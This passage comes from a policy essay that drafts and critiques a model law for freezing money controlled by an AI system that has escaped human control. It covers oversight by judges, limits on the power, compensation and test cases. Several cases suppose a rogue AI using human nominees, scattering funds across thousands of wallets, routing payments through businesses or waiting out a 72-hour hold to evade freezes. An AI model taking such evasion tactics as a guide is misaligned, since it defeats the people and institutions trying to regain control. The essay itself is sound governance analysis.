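3. No official may use this power, or information obtained under it, for any other purpose. Other purposes include tax, immigration, trade, public order and the investigation of any crime unconnected with the certified system.
4. The Agency may demand records only of a named account or wallet that evidence already links to the system. It must store them apart from all other data, show them to nobody except the overseer and the courts, and delete them within 90 days after the event and any claims about it end.
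5. No order takes effect until the overseer has seen the evidence and allowed it. The overseer must be a serving judge whom neither the Agency nor its minister can choose or remove, and may stop an order at any time.
6. Every order ends after 14 days. A court may renew it on fresh evidence, for no more than 90 days in all.
7. No regulation, proclamation or amendment to another law may add a target or a measure to this Act. Only a new Act that names the addition may do so.
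8. If the Agency freezes funds that the system did not control, the government must pay their owner a fixed sum for each day and any further proven loss, whether or not an official was at fault.

The control test follows the narrower wording the Treasury adopted for terrorist designations after a judge found "otherwise associated with" too vague. The last sentence of the first part is meant to stop officials moving from a target to its helpers and then to those helpers' own helpers.

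The short list of measures draws on the tariff litigation, in which IEEPA's limit on measures constrained the president more than its purpose clause did. Judges seem to find it easier to rule that a power to freeze does not include a power to tax than to rule that a president's stated reason is inadequate.

Unlike the Bank Secrecy Act, the model clause names the uses it excludes, as the American law on statistics does. This also helps a junior official refuse when someone senior asks for an excluded use, because the official can point to the word "immigration" in the clause.

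The rules on records are meant to prevent bulk copies like those American agencies hold of bank reports. The requirements for separate storage and prior evidence come from the SWIFT programme. The bar on showing records to anyone else also covers foreign governments. Britain's cyber bill has a looser rule that would let officials share information with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

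The clause also models its overseer on SWIFT's overseers, who can stop a search. Their independence comes from Europe's control of the data, but a domestic agency does not depend on an outside supplier in this way. The clause therefore makes the overseer a federal judge, because the President cannot dismiss one, whereas he dismissed most of America's privacy board in 2025.

The model clause takes its automatic expiry from Canada's Emergencies Act. It limits the total length of a freeze as well as the length of each order, because American presidents have renewed some emergencies for decades. Without the total limit, a court might renew a freeze every fortnight out of habit.

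The limit requires a new Act because officials now use the 2001 order on terrorist financing against drug cartels. It includes the words "amendment to another law" because of a less famous case, in which a change to the racketeering law also widened the money laundering law.

Only the compensation provision costs the government money when it freezes an account wrongly. The provision follows Canada's Emergencies Act but adds a fixed daily sum, so people don't have to prove how two weeks without a bank account harmed them. At $200 a day, freezing all 10,000 innocent accounts in the illustration for 14 days would cost $28 million, which a treasury could afford but a finance minister would ask about.

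### Five cases

The first case is a man who runs a scam with AI agents. He tells them who to cheat and takes the profits, so no certified system controls the money and the clause does not apply. But investigators may not know he exists. They see accounts moving money as a runaway system might, which gives them reasonable grounds to freeze the accounts. If they find him a week later, the clause requires them to release the money, say nothing to the fraud squad and pay him compensation.

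That is a bad result, and the clause would probably not survive press coverage. A drafter could deny compensation to anyone later convicted of stealing the same money. Letting the Agency tip off the police would be more popular, but it would give officials a reason to use the freeze power on suspected fraudsters by calling them rogue systems. Under the model clause, some thieves will get their money back, and its supporters ought to admit this before the vote.

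Protesters who raise money with bots should be safe because the organisers set the bots' rules and can change them, even if the bots write the appeals, collect the donations and pay people's bail. Canada's 2022 order reached anyone "indirectly" engaged in the banned assemblies, but the model clause has no such provision. However, if officials certify the protesters' bot as a system outside human control, the rest of the clause can be used against the protesters, much as a president can satisfy IEEPA by declaring the threat himself. The judge can reject weak evidence about who controls the money but has no power under this clause to cancel the certificate.

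A foreign AI company whose system has escaped and that refuses to help is a harder case, because the government may have good reason to be angry with it. The clause would cover any company account the system had taken over, but not the money the company's finance staff still control. Officials would want to freeze that money anyway to force the company to cooperate. They could do so the same day by declaring an emergency under IEEPA, and the model clause would not prevent it.

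A legislature could close that route by making the new Act the only law that allows asset freezes in response to an AI emergency. It might not want to, because sanctions on a reckless foreign company could be justified and IEEPA has at least some limits of its own. But without such a rule, the clause limits officials only when they choose to use the Act, and the events of June 2026 suggest that they will use whichever power is quickest.

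The power exists to reach the rogue system's human nominee. Suppose a woman in Leeds has opened an account and makes payments from it on the system's instructions. The clause covers that money even though the account is in her name, and even if she thinks her employer is human. It does not cover her wages or savings. If everything is in one account, the bank should block only the amount that came from the system, which is hard to work out once she has spent some of the money.

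The clause fails in two versions of this case. In one, the nominee keeps the money in bitcoin and only she has the key. The companies that issue the main dollar-linked tokens can block a wallet, but bitcoin has no issuer, so the Agency has no company to order. It could order the nominee to stop, but that may achieve little if she is afraid of the system or loyal to it. In the other version, she believes in the system's cause and spends her own money on it, and the clause protects her completely. Changing that would mean freezing people's money because of what they support, and the record of terrorist financing laws gives little reason to think the freezes would stop with her.

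Finally, suppose a tax agency asks for the screening data. The text forbids the Agency to hand anything over, and because it also forbids general screening, the files should contain a few hundred accounts instead of 100 million. The ban on general screening is the stronger protection. American tax law also set strict conditions on disclosure, and the IRS still broke them by giving addresses to immigration officials.

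The clause has a gap, however. A bank that receives a freeze order will probably consider its customer suspicious and file a suspicious activity report, which the tax agency could then find in FinCEN's database without asking anyone. An American version would need another sentence forbidding banks to file a report solely because of an order and requiring FinCEN to delete any such reports it receives anyway. Banks would dislike this, since regulators punish them for reporting too little but seldom for reporting too much.

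### Whether a narrow power would be fast enough

The main objection to such a narrow power is that it might be useless in an emergency. A capable system could split its money among thousands of wallets in minutes. Officials who had to show a judge that the system controlled each wallet would still be writing their application when the last one was emptied. On this view, a narrow power is worse than none, because the public would wrongly think it was protected. The objection is serious. The Treasury had good reason to freeze Landsbanki's assets first and defend the decision later, and a bank moves much more slowly than software.

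One answer is a two-stage freeze. For the first 72 hours after certification, the Agency could hold any account or wallet that had received money from the system, directly or through a chain of payments, without showing who controlled it. The hold would stop large transfers but let people withdraw enough to live on. The judge would still see the list beforehand and could strike out names. After 72 hours, the Agency would have to release each account unless it had met the ordinary test of control for that account. The law would allow only one such hold for each certified event.

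Britain's 2010 terrorist-asset law was structured similarly, with a stricter test for longer freezes. The first stage also lets officials act lawfully in the hours when they would otherwise be looking for another statute. If Commerce had been dealing with money in June, a three-day hold would have been much milder than its order, which lasted 18 days.

But the first stage holds most of the attraction for a dishonest official. Three days is long enough to stop a march by holding the money for its coaches, or to make a small company miss its payroll. A bank with a few thousand held accounts could face a run. The judge hears only the government's side. The people affected would seldom get a hearing before the hold ended, and compensation would come too late for the march to go ahead.

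The chain of payments is also a problem, because if the system has bought something from a large online shop, the chain technically includes everyone that shop has since paid. The law could exclude businesses that received money for ordinary goods and services, or limit the number of steps, but a system that knew the rules would send its money through such a business or add another step. It could also put some of its money out of reach beforehand and wait three days.

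The deadline may not hold. At the seventieth hour, investigators would have identified some of the accounts and have a strong suspicion about the rest, and they would ask for another week. A legislature frightened by a runaway AI would probably grant it, much as Parliament hurried to restore Britain's quashed terrorist asset-freezing order in 2010.
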